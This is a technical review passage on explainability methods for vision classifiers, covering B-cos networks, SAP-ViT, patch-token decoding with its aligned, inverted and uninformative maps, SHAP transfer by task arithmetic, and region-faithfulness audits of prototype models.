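B-cos training uses binary cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the logit for the correct class rises. Since each unit's output is largest when its weights point along its input, raising that logit over many images turns the weights towards patterns that recur in the class. A larger *B* strengthens this effect but lowers accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, raising *B* from 1.25 to 2.5 improved localisation but reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

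This derivation applies less well to the later transformers. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* requires each layer's output to scale the final score, so it uses normalisation only when computing attention weights. Its successor put normalisation back into the main path to make training easier. Arya and colleagues note that normalisation after a B-cos layer cancels the length of that layer's weights, so fixing the length to one has no effect. The evidence for alignment in these networks therefore comes more from experiments than from the bound.

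An exact map can also be hard to read. Some of the convolutional networks learned to raise the logits of all classes using the edges of the image, then used the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. Their maps correctly showed bright borders. Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets so that the networks would rely on positive evidence from the object, and the bright borders disappeared because the networks no longer used the image edges to raise every logit.

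B-cos networks also store each pixel as six numbers, $[r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b]$. A black pixel would otherwise be all zeros and get no credit, like the cow's black markings under integrated gradients. The six-number code gives every colour its own direction, so one can display a row of $W(x)$ as a colour picture. These pictures often look like cut-outs of the object, but this is weak evidence that the map is faithful, because training pushes the weights to resemble the input.

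### Accuracy and localisation

The early 2023 transformers took their input features from a B-cos DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with fixed weights. On ImageNet they were about as accurate as standard transformers built on a standard DenseNet, though *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* cautions that ViT accuracy depends heavily on the training recipe.

The later study gives a clearer comparison because Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos and standard transformers with the same protocol for 90 epochs. Half of the models have a convolutional stem, which is four convolutional layers that process the image before the transformer. Localisation in the table is the percentage of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph in a grid of four. Uniform attribution would score 25%. Both maps are computed for the same B-cos network.

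| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, B-cos | Localisation, built-in map | Localisation, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 57.6 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 | 69.2 | 72.1 | 57.1 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 55.2 |
| ViT-L | 75.8 | 75.1 | 74.0 | 56.3 |
| ViT-Ti with stem | 72.6 | 67.3 | 86.8 | 56.5 |
| ViT-S with stem | 75.7 | 74.5 | 87.4 | 57.0 |
| ViT-B with stem | 76.8 | 77.1 | 86.5 | 57.9 |
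| ViT-L with stem | 77.9 | 77.8 | 87.3 | 57.4 |

The loss of accuracy is large for the smallest models and almost disappears for the largest. However, the standard models are modest baselines, since DeiT-B exceeds 81% with a longer training recipe, and the experiment does not show whether a B-cos transformer could match that. HiT-B is slightly more accurate than the B-cos model without a stem, which reaches 74.4%, but 2.1 points less accurate than the one with a stem.

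Böhle and colleagues suggest that the convolutional stem improves the maps because attention then starts from more meaningful tokens and is less likely to mix patches that look alike but belong to different things. HiT cannot use such convolutions because they overlap, but overlap is not a problem for a B-cos map because it traces the computation back to the pixels.

The grid test favoured the method in some respects. It used 500 grids of photographs that the model had classified correctly and with high confidence. Because a grid is an unusual input for global attention, the researchers ran each transformer on overlapping windows the size of one photograph, moving half a photograph at a time. Four of the nine windows therefore contained a single photograph, so the model could not mix in information from other tiles. The test shows that the maps distinguish classes, but it is a weak test of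 whether they trace mixing correctly.

*Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* shrank the whole grid to the size of one image, which makes the test harder. Its built-in maps scored 2.47 times as high as rollout, the best of the other methods on the same networks. Rollout ignores the class, so it averages 25%, which is chance. This suggests that the built-in maps scored around 62% and that none of the other methods beat chance.

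### Converting trained networks, and later work

Arya and colleagues showed in 2024 that one need not train a B-cos network from scratch. An ordinary network is already a B-cos network with $B=1$, unnormalised weights and biases. They convert it as follows:

1. Rewrite the first layer to accept six colour channels, giving half of each weight to the original channel and the negative of that half to its complement. This leaves the output unchanged.
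2. Set *B* to 2 and remove all biases.
3. Fine-tune the network on its original task to recover the lost accuracy.

The ViT-Ti converted in this way reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the B-cos version trained from scratch, and the ViT-S reached 75.2% compared with 69.2%. Both converted models took 10 epochs to match the accuracy that training from scratch reached in 90. The gains shrink as the models get larger, and the two largest models with a stem did slightly worse than when trained from scratch. Localisation was about as good as for the original B-cos networks. Removing the biases improved it, as a converted ResNet-18 scored 87.6% on localisation without them and 47.2% with them, at nearly the same accuracy.

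Conversion can still lower a strong network's accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained with a better recipe fell from 80.9% to 77.3%, the largest loss among the twelve networks.

Arya and colleagues also converted a convolutional version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Maps explaining how well the whole image matched a phrase such as "a photo of a cow" were diffuse. They became much sharper when the researchers gave more weight to the image features closest to the phrase. However, the sharper maps explain this reweighted score rather than the score the model uses.

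Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly applied the method to new tasks. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) traces a grid pattern in the maps of convolutional B-cos networks to layers that skip positions as they shrink the image. Replacing these with layers that blur before shrinking removed the pattern and kept accuracy comparable to that of standard networks. DAVE, which also improves B-cos maps, averages such patterns out of the explanation without changing the network. *FaCT* (2025) inserts a bias-free sparse autoencoder into a B-cos network so that each logit splits exactly into contributions from learned concepts. This could help when a heat map shows where the evidence is but not which feature it is. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies B-cos units to image generation, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applies them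 to graph networks.

### Is it a gradient method?

One backward pass computes the row of $W(x)$ for a class. The software treats the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants, as DAVE does, and it also freezes the cosine factors. With these fixed, the model is a linear map, so the gradient of the class's output is that class's row of the matrix.

The gradient of the full model also accounts for changes in those factors. For the unit with weight (1, 0), the output is $x_1^2/\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$ when $x_1$ is positive. At (3, 4) the two maps are:

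| | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos weight | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Full gradient | 0.984 | −0.288 | |
| Input × B-cos weight | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Input × full gradient | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.80 |

The second input has a negative gradient because increasing it turns the input vector away from the weight vector. Its B-cos weight is zero because it contributes nothing to the unit's output. The B-cos map therefore measures how much each input contributes to the output, while the full gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each input.

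Both products in the table sum to the output, so a correct total does not show that a map divides the credit correctly. Input × gradient has the correct total here because doubling the input of a B-cos unit doubles its output, and input × gradient sums to the output for any such function. Softmax attention and normalisation generally destroy this property, but $W(x)x$ still sums to the output exactly. The argument for $W(x)$ is that it uses the factors the network applied to this image.

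*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) applies the same distinction to ordinary networks. The frozen map equals the gradient for ReLU and max pooling, but not for attention, normalisation or smooth activations such as GELU. The paper argues that the weights of standard networks already align meaningfully with their inputs, so readable maps don't require retraining.

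Their results support this only in part. In the two convolutional networks they tested, the frozen map is the noisy gradient, so they soften the on-off decisions of the ReLUs during the backward pass. On ResNet-50, softening them raised the share of attribution on the correct images of a mosaic from 0.63 to 0.75. But the softened map no longer describes the exact computation, and its entries need not add up to the logit. On a transformer, where they left attention unsoftened, replacing gradients with their maps improved results in 13 of 20 comparisons and worsened them in five.

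### What the exact sum leaves open

$W(x)$ is exact for the image that produced it, but changing the image changes the matrix. In the earlier unit with weight (1, 0), the second input contributes nothing to the output of 1.8, yet setting it to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. Inputs can also reinforce each other. If cow and grass each supply 0.6 to a unit that weights them equally, the output is 0.85 and the map attributes 0.42 to each. Either alone would give 0.30, so removing one lowers the output by 0.55.

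In HiT too, a patch's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, but other patches can change only the coefficients of that patch's vector. In a B-cos transformer, other patches can also change how the MLPs process the patch's information, because the cosines depend on tokens that already mix several patches.

The erasure test in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* suggests that the rankings are still useful. The test erased up to a quarter of the pixels, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and measured the area between the two confidence curves. On average, the area for the built-in map was 1.99 times that for rollout, the next best method. The test used only the 250 images that each model classified most confidently. It also erased pixels by setting all six channels to zero, which does not correspond to any colour and favours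 maps that multiply the input by a weight.

For a particular region, one can measure what the map leaves out. If $x'$ is the image with the region altered, the change in the scores splits exactly into two parts:

$$W(x)x - W(x')x' = \underbrace{W(x)(x-x')}_{\text{direct contribution}} + \underbrace{\big(W(x)-W(x')\big)x'}_{\text{change in the matrix}}$$

In the single-unit example, the direct part is 0 and the change in the matrix accounts for the whole difference of −1.2. To check whether a classifier relied on the grass, an auditor can replace the grass, run the network again and compare the two parts. If the part due to the change in the matrix is large, the grass affected how the network processed the cow, even if the grass is dark on the map.

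## Can the patch tokens of an ordinary transformer supply the map?

HiT and B-cos transformers both change the computation inside the blocks. A smaller change is to keep the ordinary blocks, with full attention between patches, and alter only the classifier that follows them. The patch tokens that leave the last block already form a grid, but the usual classifier does not use them. If each token held evidence about its own patch, the tokens would supply a map with almost no extra computation.

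IA-ViT, which Qiang and colleagues proposed in 2023, passes the patch tokens to a small second network, the interpreter. As Mondal and Jagtap describe it, a predictor classifies from the class token as usual, while the interpreter makes a prediction from the patch tokens alone, using a single attention head and an MLP. Training combines a classification loss, a distillation loss that pulls the interpreter's output towards the predictor's, and a term that increases the similarity between their attention. The interpreter's attention serves as the map.

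IA-ViT still uses one computation to explain another. Two networks can agree on every answer while using different evidence, as Wiegreffe and Pinter showed for text with an adversarial model. The map also consists of attention weights, so it leaves out the value vectors those weights multiply.

### How SAP-ViT adds up its patches

*SAP-ViT* removes this gap by making the patch tokens produce the prediction. It keeps a pretrained encoder, class token included, but its classifier does not use the class token. For each patch token $e_i$ that leaves the last block, a small MLP *f* computes a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

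$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp f(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp f(e_j)}, \qquad s_c = b_c + \sum_{i}\underbrace{\alpha_i\,(w_c\cdot e_i)}_{C_{i,c}}$$

The logit of class *c* is therefore a sum with one term per token. Suppose that a brain scan has three tokens with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the classifier for glioma, a type of tumour, gives them scores of −0.5, 3 and 1. The terms are −0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7. If the classifier for meningioma, another type, gives the same tokens scores of 2, −1 and 1, the weights stay the same but the terms become 1.2, −0.3 and 0.1.

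To keep the map readable, training adds a penalty on the entropy of the weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i\log\alpha_i$$

With 196 equal weights, the entropy is $\log 196 = 5.28$. It falls to 2.30 if ten tokens share the weight equally, and to zero if one token has all of it. Penalizing entropy concentrates the prediction on a few tokens, but it does not limit how many patches those tokens draw information from, because the earlier attention layers are unrestricted. A network could keep the penalty low by collecting evidence from the whole image in a single token.

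The term $C_{i,c}$ is an exact contribution of an output token, but attention has already mixed the patches. To estimate which ones supplied the token's information, *SAP-ViT* adds a step called back-mapping. This uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses its input into a slightly noisy vector and the other reconstructs the input from that vector and some extra information. Write $e_0^k$ for patch *k*'s embedding before the first block and $e_N^k$ for the token at the same position after the last. With the classifier frozen, back-mapping works as follows:

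1. An encoder takes $e_0^k$ and $e_N^k$ and produces a context vector.
2. A decoder reconstructs $e_N^k$ from the context vector and $e_0^k$. Since the decoder already has the patch's own embedding, the context vector should come to hold whatever else the final token contains.
3. A further small network *g* projects the encoder's mean output $\mu_k$ into the space of the input embeddings.
4. For a new image, take the *K* tokens with the largest weights $\alpha_k$, compare each one's projected context vector with every patch embedding, and add up the similarities:

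$$A_j = \sum_{k\in\text{top }K}\cos\big(g(\mu_k),\,e_0^j\big)$$

The map that users see is *A*.

### Two weak points in the final map

The formula for $A_j$ does not depend on the class. It selects tokens by $\alpha_k$ and weights them equally, so the classifier's weights $w_c$ have no effect on the map. In the brain-scan example with $K=1$, the map for glioma is based on the token with weight 0.6, although that token lowered the glioma logit. The map for meningioma is identical, although the same token contributed more than the entire meningioma logit. SAP-ViT computes exact signed contributions for every class but doesn't use them in its map, which therefore has the same fault as a heat map of attention weights. An easy correction would be to select tokens by $C_{k,c}$ and weight their similarity maps by it.

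The other problem lies in the training of *g*. An autoencoder's internal vectors have no natural relation to patch embeddings, so *SAP-ViT* adds a loss to make the two comparable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 1 - \cos\big(g(\mu_k),\,e_0^k\big)$$

This loss pulls the projected context vector towards the embedding of the token's own patch, but the context vector is supposed to represent what came from other patches. Suppose the token over an empty corner has collected its evidence from a tumour. The map should mark the tumour, but the loss is lowest when *g* returns the corner's embedding. The encoder receives that embedding as an input and can pass it on, which makes the loss easy to reduce. If training drives the loss to zero, the back-mapping marks the selected tokens' own positions and any patches that resemble them, which is the reading by position that it was meant to correct.

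The reconstruction loss pushes information from other patches into the context vector. But neither loss contains the embedding of any patch other than *k*, so nothing trains *g* to point to the patch that supplied that information. *SAP-ViT* describes the result as an approximate association, not a recovery of causal contributions. Even that claim may be too strong until someone tests it on a network where the source of the information is known.

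### Results on medical images

*SAP-ViT* reports higher accuracy with the new head than with an ordinary ViT of the same configuration on four public medical imaging datasets. Accuracy rose from 97.3% to 99.3% on a dataset of 7,023 brain scans in four classes, from 92.9% to 95.5% on 21,165 chest X-rays in four classes that include COVID, from 88.8% to 90.9% on 5,856 chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, and from 78.0% to 87.8% on 780 breast ultrasound images in three classes. These tasks have few classes, so the results are weak evidence that the same would hold on ImageNet, where HiT lost six to ten points.

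The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, where higher is better. SHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling.

| Method | Brain MRI | COVID X-ray | Pneumonia X-ray | Breast ultrasound | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-ViT | 0.333 | 0.228 | 0.130 | 0.171 | 0.216 |
| LIME | 0.138 | 0.121 | 0.248 | 0.066 | 0.143 |
| Attention rollout | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.067 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.117 | 0.055 | 0.187 | 0.163 | 0.131 |
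| SHAP | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.076 | −0.013 | 0.055 |
| IA-ViT | −0.007 | 0.014 | −0.003 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

SAP-ViT has the best mean and leads clearly on the brain scans and the COVID X-rays. Its lead over Grad-CAM on ultrasound is well within the reported spread. On the pneumonia X-rays it comes fourth, far behind LIME. *SAP-ViT* suggests that a preference for few patches does harm there because signs of pneumonia spread across the lungs, and supports this with measurements of how evenly texture varies over the images. But the COVID X-rays are almost as diffuse by the same measurements (a normalised entropy of 0.949 against 0.953), and SAP-ViT does best on them, so the explanation is at most partial.

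A more serious problem is that the post-hoc methods (LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and rollout) all ran on the ordinary ViT, so their raw areas are not directly comparable with SAP-ViT's. LIME has a lower (better) deletion area than SAP-ViT on all four datasets, for example 0.363 against 0.449 on the COVID X-rays. SAP-ViT's advantage comes entirely from insertion, where it scores 0.677 against 0.484. A network that stays more confident on half-erased images would have higher deletion and insertion areas regardless of how good its map was. Running LIME and rollout on SAP-ViT itself would have separated this effect from the quality of the map.

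The ablations suggest the same. Without the alignment loss, nothing ties the context vectors to the patch embeddings, and *SAP-ViT* warns that their similarity may then be meaningless. Removing the loss lowered the score on the brain scans from 0.333 to 0.087, with a spread of 0.158. But the score barely changed on the COVID X-rays (0.228 to 0.202) or on ultrasound (0.171 to 0.161), and the weakened map still beat every post-hoc method on the COVID X-rays. Either the unaligned vectors happen to resemble the relevant patches, or much of the score does not depend on the back-mapping. Scoring a random ranking of patches on the same network would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

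Removing the entropy penalty lowered the scores more, to −0.060, 0.039, 0.054 and 0.103. The penalty changes the classifier as well as the map, so this comparison is also between two different networks.

IA-ViT's near-zero scores also call for caution. Mondal and Jagtap report that it did significantly better than post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. In the medical experiments, it hardly learned some of the tasks. On ultrasound, its average sensitivity over the three classes was 0.341, compared with 0.333 for a model that always gives the same answer. The probability of such an answer barely depends on any patch, so no map could score well. On the brain scans, however, IA-ViT was 90.5% accurate and its map still scored −0.007, which poor training cannot fully explain.

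### Reading a class score from a patch token

SAP-ViT applies a linear classifier to patch tokens and treats the result as evidence located at those tokens. Researchers often do the same with ordinary classifiers, without retraining them. This method, called patch decoding, applies the model's class-token head to each patch token and displays the logit for a class such as "cow" at each position. The idea comes from language models, where the logit lens of 2020 turns the hidden state of any layer into a prediction of the next word. However, a language model's output matrix decodes individual tokens during training, while the head in most vision transformers is trained only on the class token.

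In October 2026, Schaffer and colleagues tested whether the resulting maps mean what people take them to mean. For each photograph in PartImageNet++, which comes with outlines of the objects, they averaged the decoded score of the true class over the tokens on the object and over those on the background. They then counted the share of images in which the object's average was higher:

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{\#\{\text{images with } S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}\}}{\#\{\text{images}\}}$$

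They call a model aligned if this share is at least two thirds and inverted if it is below one third. Between those values, the map does not separate object from background. For classifiers whose loss does not affect the last layer's patch tokens, they decoded the previous layer's tokens. For CLIP, which has no fixed classes, they compared each token with the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

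| Model | Share with the object higher | Top-1 accuracy on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-S/16, trained on ImageNet only | 98.4% | 89.7% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | – |

The contrast is most striking between the two Small models, which have the same size and patches, learned from the same labelled images and are about equally accurate, but produce opposite maps. In DeiT-S, the head gives the average object token a logit of −4.73 for the true class and the average background token −0.57. Because these logits are negative, object tokens could score lower just by being longer vectors, so Schaffer and colleagues repeated the test with the cosine between token and class weights, which ignores length. The share was 1.3%,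 which shows that the object tokens do point further away from the weights of the correct class than the background tokens do.

Every contrastive model that Schaffer and colleagues tested, meaning one trained to match images with captions, was inverted. The inversion persisted without CLIP's softmax loss, which was an obvious possible cause because it makes all the captions in a batch compete. They trained a model of the same architecture with SigLIP's loss, which judges each image-caption pair separately, and it was also inverted, with a share of 22.5%. Among 29 OpenCLIP models, the share ranged from 2.0% to 13.8% and tended to fall with more training data. Earlier work had noticed the effect in CLIP and treated it as a flaw to fix, but Schaffer and colleagues argue that nothing in the training requires a patch token to score well under the head.

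Reversing an inverted model's map works only if the inversion is uniform, and in DINOv2-L/14 it is not. In the second-to-last layer, its maps were inverted for animals and uninformative for other objects. In the last layer, they were uninformative for animals and aligned for other objects. Register tokens are not a reliable fix either, since adding them raised the share from 75.6% to 96.8% in the largest DINOv2 model but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in the next largest.

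The share $\mathcal{A}$ measures plausibility, so if a classifier recognised cows by the pasture around them, a faithful map of it would count as inverted. It would be surprising if DeiT-S classified nearly every photograph by its background, but photographs alone cannot rule this out.

### Synthetic images and random seeds

Schaffer and colleagues built images whose background is pure noise, unrelated to the class. Each image measures 20 × 20 pixels and contains one 8 × 8 object at a random place. For the classifiers, the object's pixels come from a Gaussian distribution with a different mean for each of 10 or 20 classes. Any evidence for the class must come from the object, so a high score on the background cannot reflect the content of those pixels. The ViTs have 12 layers and divide the image into a 10 × 10 grid of patches.

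The regime depended mainly on how strongly the object's pixels varied compared with the noise. Classifiers tended to produce aligned maps when the noise was stronger, inverted maps when the object was stronger, and uninformative maps when the two were about equal. Contrastive models instead produced inverted maps at both extremes and aligned maps when the two were about equal. The maps did not depend on how well the models did the task, since almost all the classifiers came close to 100% accuracy in the settings with the clearest regimes.

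These were only tendencies. Schaffer and colleagues trained each configuration from three random starting points, and the three runs of one contrastive configuration produced one aligned, one inverted and one uninformative model. A developer who retrains a model with a new seed would therefore have to check it again. Some classifiers also split by class, as DINOv2-L/14 does.

### One optimal classifier with three kinds of map

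A theorem in the same paper explains how this is possible. The image is a row of *N* numbers. One of them, at a random position, comes from the distribution of the object's class, and the others are background noise. Let $\ell_{i,n}$ be the evidence for class *i* at position *n*, which is proportional to how much likelier the number there is under class *i* than under the background. The best possible classifier does not know where the object is, so it adds up the evidence from all positions:

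$$s_i = \log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad v_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_{i,n}$$

where $\beta_i$ is a constant for the class.

A transformer with one attention layer can compute this exactly. Each patch token carries its own $\ell_{i,n}$ for every class, and the class token starts with zeros in those places. Attention gives all tokens equal weight, and its value matrix multiplies what it collects by a number that depends on a free parameter $\gamma$, so that every token receives $\gamma v_i$. The head divides by $\gamma$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$. Thanks to the skip connection, a patch token also keeps its own evidence. The same head therefore gives

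$$\text{class token: } \log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad \text{patch token } n\text{: } \log\!\Big(v_i + \frac{\ell_{i,n}}{\gamma}\Big) + \beta_i$$

The parameter cancels for the class token but not for the patches. Suppose that the evidence for "cow" is 6 at the object and 1 at each of two background positions, so $v = 8$. Leaving out $\beta$, the scores are:

| $\gamma$ | Class logit | Object patch | Background patch | Map |
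|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.64 | 2.20 | aligned |
| −1 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.95 | inverted |
| 100 | 2.08 | 2.09 | 2.08 | uninformative |

All three networks give the same logits for every image, so any loss computed from the logits has the same value for all three. The theorem covers $\gamma > 0$ and $\gamma \le -1$. Between −1 and 0, the head might have to take the logarithm of a negative number.

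In a single image, a background number may by chance look more like a cow than the object does, so the theorem concerns the average. For an object value *x* and a background value *y*, let $D(x,y)$ be the difference between their decoded scores, and let $L$ be the likelihood ratio of object to background. The formula for the patch score shows that *D* always has the sign of $\gamma\,(L(x)-L(y))$. Object values follow the background distribution reweighted by *L*, and swapping *x* and *y* reverses the sign of *D*. Together these facts turn the expected difference into

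$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{obj}} - S_{\text{bg}}] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\,\sim\,\text{background}}\big[(L(x)-L(y))\,D(x,y)\big]$$

The product in the brackets has the same sign as $\gamma\,(L(x)-L(y))^2$, so it is zero when $L(x)=L(y)$ and otherwise has the sign of $\gamma$. The average difference is therefore positive for aligned networks and negative for inverted ones, provided that the class differs from the background.

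The logarithm in the head is unusual, but the result does not depend on it. Schaffer and colleagues show that a linear head makes the same decisions and has the same three regimes, though it no longer gives the exact probabilities. The toy model has just one attention layer, and its tokens are wider relative to the number of classes than those of many real networks. It shows that a perfect classifier can have any of the three kinds of map, but it gives no way to predict which kind a given network will have.

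The theorem also resolves an apparent conflict with the finding of Raghu and colleagues that final tokens resemble their own patches. Their similarity statistic stays the same when all the tokens are rotated or reflected in the same way, and reversing every sign is such a reflection. A token can therefore carry its own patch's evidence with the wrong sign without lowering its measured similarity to that patch.

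### What carries over to additive heads

In the theorem, neither the logit nor the loss depends on the patch scores. In SAP-ViT, the logit is the sum of the patch terms, so the loss trains the tokens that the head decodes, and the terms for the correct class cannot all be low when that class's logit is high. The percentages for DeiT-S and CLIP therefore do not transfer to SAP-ViT, and nobody appears to have measured the corresponding percentage for it.

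DINOv2 comes closest to a test. Its head takes the class token concatenated with the mean of the patch tokens, so part of the logit is a sum over patches. But Schaffer and colleagues substituted each patch token for the class token and left the mean unchanged, so they decoded the patches with the class token's weights instead of the weights applied to the mean. A second head trained on the class token alone gave nearly the same shares, which supports the method for ordinary classifiers but does not test the part of the logit that is a sum over patches.

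The central point of the theorem does carry over, as a small construction shows. (It is not in either paper.) Let patch *n* hold an amount $u_n$ of evidence for "cow", with mean $\bar u$ over the *N* patches. A last attention layer with equal weights adds $m\bar u$ to every token, and the head averages the tokens and divides by $1+m$. Then

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\frac{u_n + m\bar u}{1+m} = \bar u, \qquad C_n = \frac{u_n + m\bar u}{N(1+m)}$$

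The logit is the same for every *m* other than −1, but the contributions are not. With evidence of 6 at the cow and 0 at two patches of grass, the logit is 2, and it splits up as follows:

| *m* | Cow | Grass | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 98 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 2 |

In each row, the token contributions add up exactly to the logit that the loss trains. In the second row, the cow's token lowers the "cow" logit and the grass tokens contribute more than the whole logit, although the grass patches held no evidence. Attention has moved the evidence, and the sum correctly shows where it ended up. These contributions belong to output tokens, and their relation to input patches depends only on how the tokens mix. HiT's patch tokens never attend to one another, so evidence cannot move between them in this way.

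SAP-ViT's entropy penalty rules out the equal weights in this construction, but it doesn't control which tokens get the weight. The penalty is lowest when one token has all of it, and that could be the top-left token in every image, acting as a class token. Training may well avoid such solutions, since a pretrained encoder already holds much local information in its patch tokens. But Raghu and colleagues' result gives reason for doubt, because localisation was weaker in the ViT that classified from the average of its patch tokens. One would have to check each trained model, for instance by erasing the patches with the highest contributions and seeing whether the logit falls.

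### Training patch tokens to explain

If ordinary training leaves the patch scores undetermined, a further loss can determine them. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, train CLIP's image encoder so that the class score of each patch token matches that patch's SHAP value. They then transfer the ability to other classifiers by task arithmetic, which treats the difference between the weights of two networks as a direction that one can add to a third:

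1. Fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet for classification only.
2. Fine-tune another copy on ImageNet with a second loss, which compares the decoded patch scores for the true class with SHAP values computed from 500 partly hidden versions of each image.
3. Subtract the weights of the first network from those of the second.
4. Add 0.7 times this difference to a CLIP model fine-tuned for another task, such as recognising traffic signs.

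The last step requires no SHAP values for the new task. It lowered mean accuracy across ten datasets only from 89.0% to 88.6%. The rank correlation between the patch scores and SHAP rose from −0.145 to 0.200, compared with 0.242 for models trained with SHAP values on the new task. The negative starting value fits the inversion that Schaffer and colleagues found in CLIP. The top patch matched SHAP's in 0.9% of images before the transfer, below the 2% expected from guessing among 49 patches, and in 13.3% afterwards.

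Agreement with SHAP is an imperfect target because SHAP's estimates are noisy. The top ten patches from two SHAP runs with 500 samples each overlapped by only 0.211, less than the 0.279 overlap between the transferred map and the reference. Yoshikawa and colleagues therefore also erased patches and measured the effect on the edited model's predictions. Across ten datasets and four erasure metrics, the patch scores did at least as well as SHAP computed for the same model in 36 of 40 comparisons, and better than random scores in all 40.

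The direction of the change matters. A random change of equal size had almost no effect, while the part of the change in the last six blocks alone recovered 84% of the gain in rank correlation. But training with SHAP maps shuffled between images, from which a network can learn little beyond what an average map looks like, recovered 96% of that gain, though only 57% of the gain for the top patch. Most of the improvement in overall ranking therefore seems to come from learning where important patches usually are. The choice of the top patch depends more on the image.

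The transferred map is a learned estimate of SHAP values that takes one forward pass instead of hundreds. It does not decompose the prediction, because the logit still comes from the class token alone. The patch scores are a second output computed alongside the logit, so they need not sum to any particular value. The method also changes the classifier's weights, and Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend post-hoc methods such as SHAP where the deployed model must stay unchanged.

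## How much evidence comes from outside the region that a map shows?

Many interpretable classifiers explain a prediction by pointing to a few regions, such as a bird's head and wing, instead of scoring every patch. In a vision transformer, they usually compute a region's evidence from the last block's output tokens for the patches in that region. Attention has already mixed information between patches by then, so the evidence attributed to the head may partly come from the wing or the sky.

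### Prototypes and parts

The best-known design is ProtoPNet, a convolutional network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It learns ten prototypes per class and sets each one equal to the features at one position in a training image. For a new image, it measures the distance *d* from each prototype to the features at every position and converts each distance into a similarity, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and a weighted sum of these values gives the logits. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.95 and the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.45. The user sees the matching region next to the training region it resembles.

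*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, lists the reasons for considering ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its final layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent real parts of the training data. All this can be true even if the features at the bird's head also describe other parts of the image. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* by altering only the pixels outside the region shown to the user, to lower the prototype's similarity as far as possible. In one illustrated case, it fell by 75%. They reduce the problem, but do not eliminate it, by hiding everything outside the region in a second pass during training and penalising any change in the similarity map.

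Token mixing makes the problem worse in transformers. *ProtoPFormer* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compares some prototypes with the class token and others with patch tokens. Xue, Huang and colleagues report that prototypes transferred directly to a transformer often responded to the background, which they attribute to attention. They therefore discard background tokens before the last block and train each prototype to respond at one compact spot. Both steps change where the map is bright, but the remaining tokens have already mixed with the background tokens in the earlier blocks. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtoViT, which matches several small sub-prototypes to neighbouring tokens. It first subtracts the class token from each patch token, so every feature it compares explicitly includes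 a summary of the whole image. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) sorts the patch tokens into a few parts, averages the tokens of each part, and takes the mean of the parts' class scores.

### The isolation audit

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams measure how much these classifiers depend on evidence from elsewhere. Their standard is region faithfulness, which requires that the evidence for a region come from that region alone. The audit works as follows:

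1. Take the regions that a trained classifier uses to explain its prediction.
2. Encode each region in isolation, passing only its own patch tokens through the blocks, together with the class and register tokens.
3. Let the classifier predict from the separately encoded regions, and measure its accuracy.
4. Retrain the last blocks and the classifier head under the same restriction, and measure the accuracy again.

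Isolation removes all other patch tokens from the sequence, since greyed-out patches would still attract attention.

A separate test works on pixels. Let $E_n$ be the evidence that the classifier reports for region *n* in the intact image. Let $A_n$ be its evidence for the same region after the removal of everything else, and $B_n$ its evidence after the removal of region *n* alone. Removal means replacing pixels with the mean colour, a blurred copy or noise. Two ratios then measure the leak:

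$$\text{conflation} = \frac{\sum_n |E_n - A_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|}, \qquad \text{retained} = \frac{\sum_n |B_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|}$$

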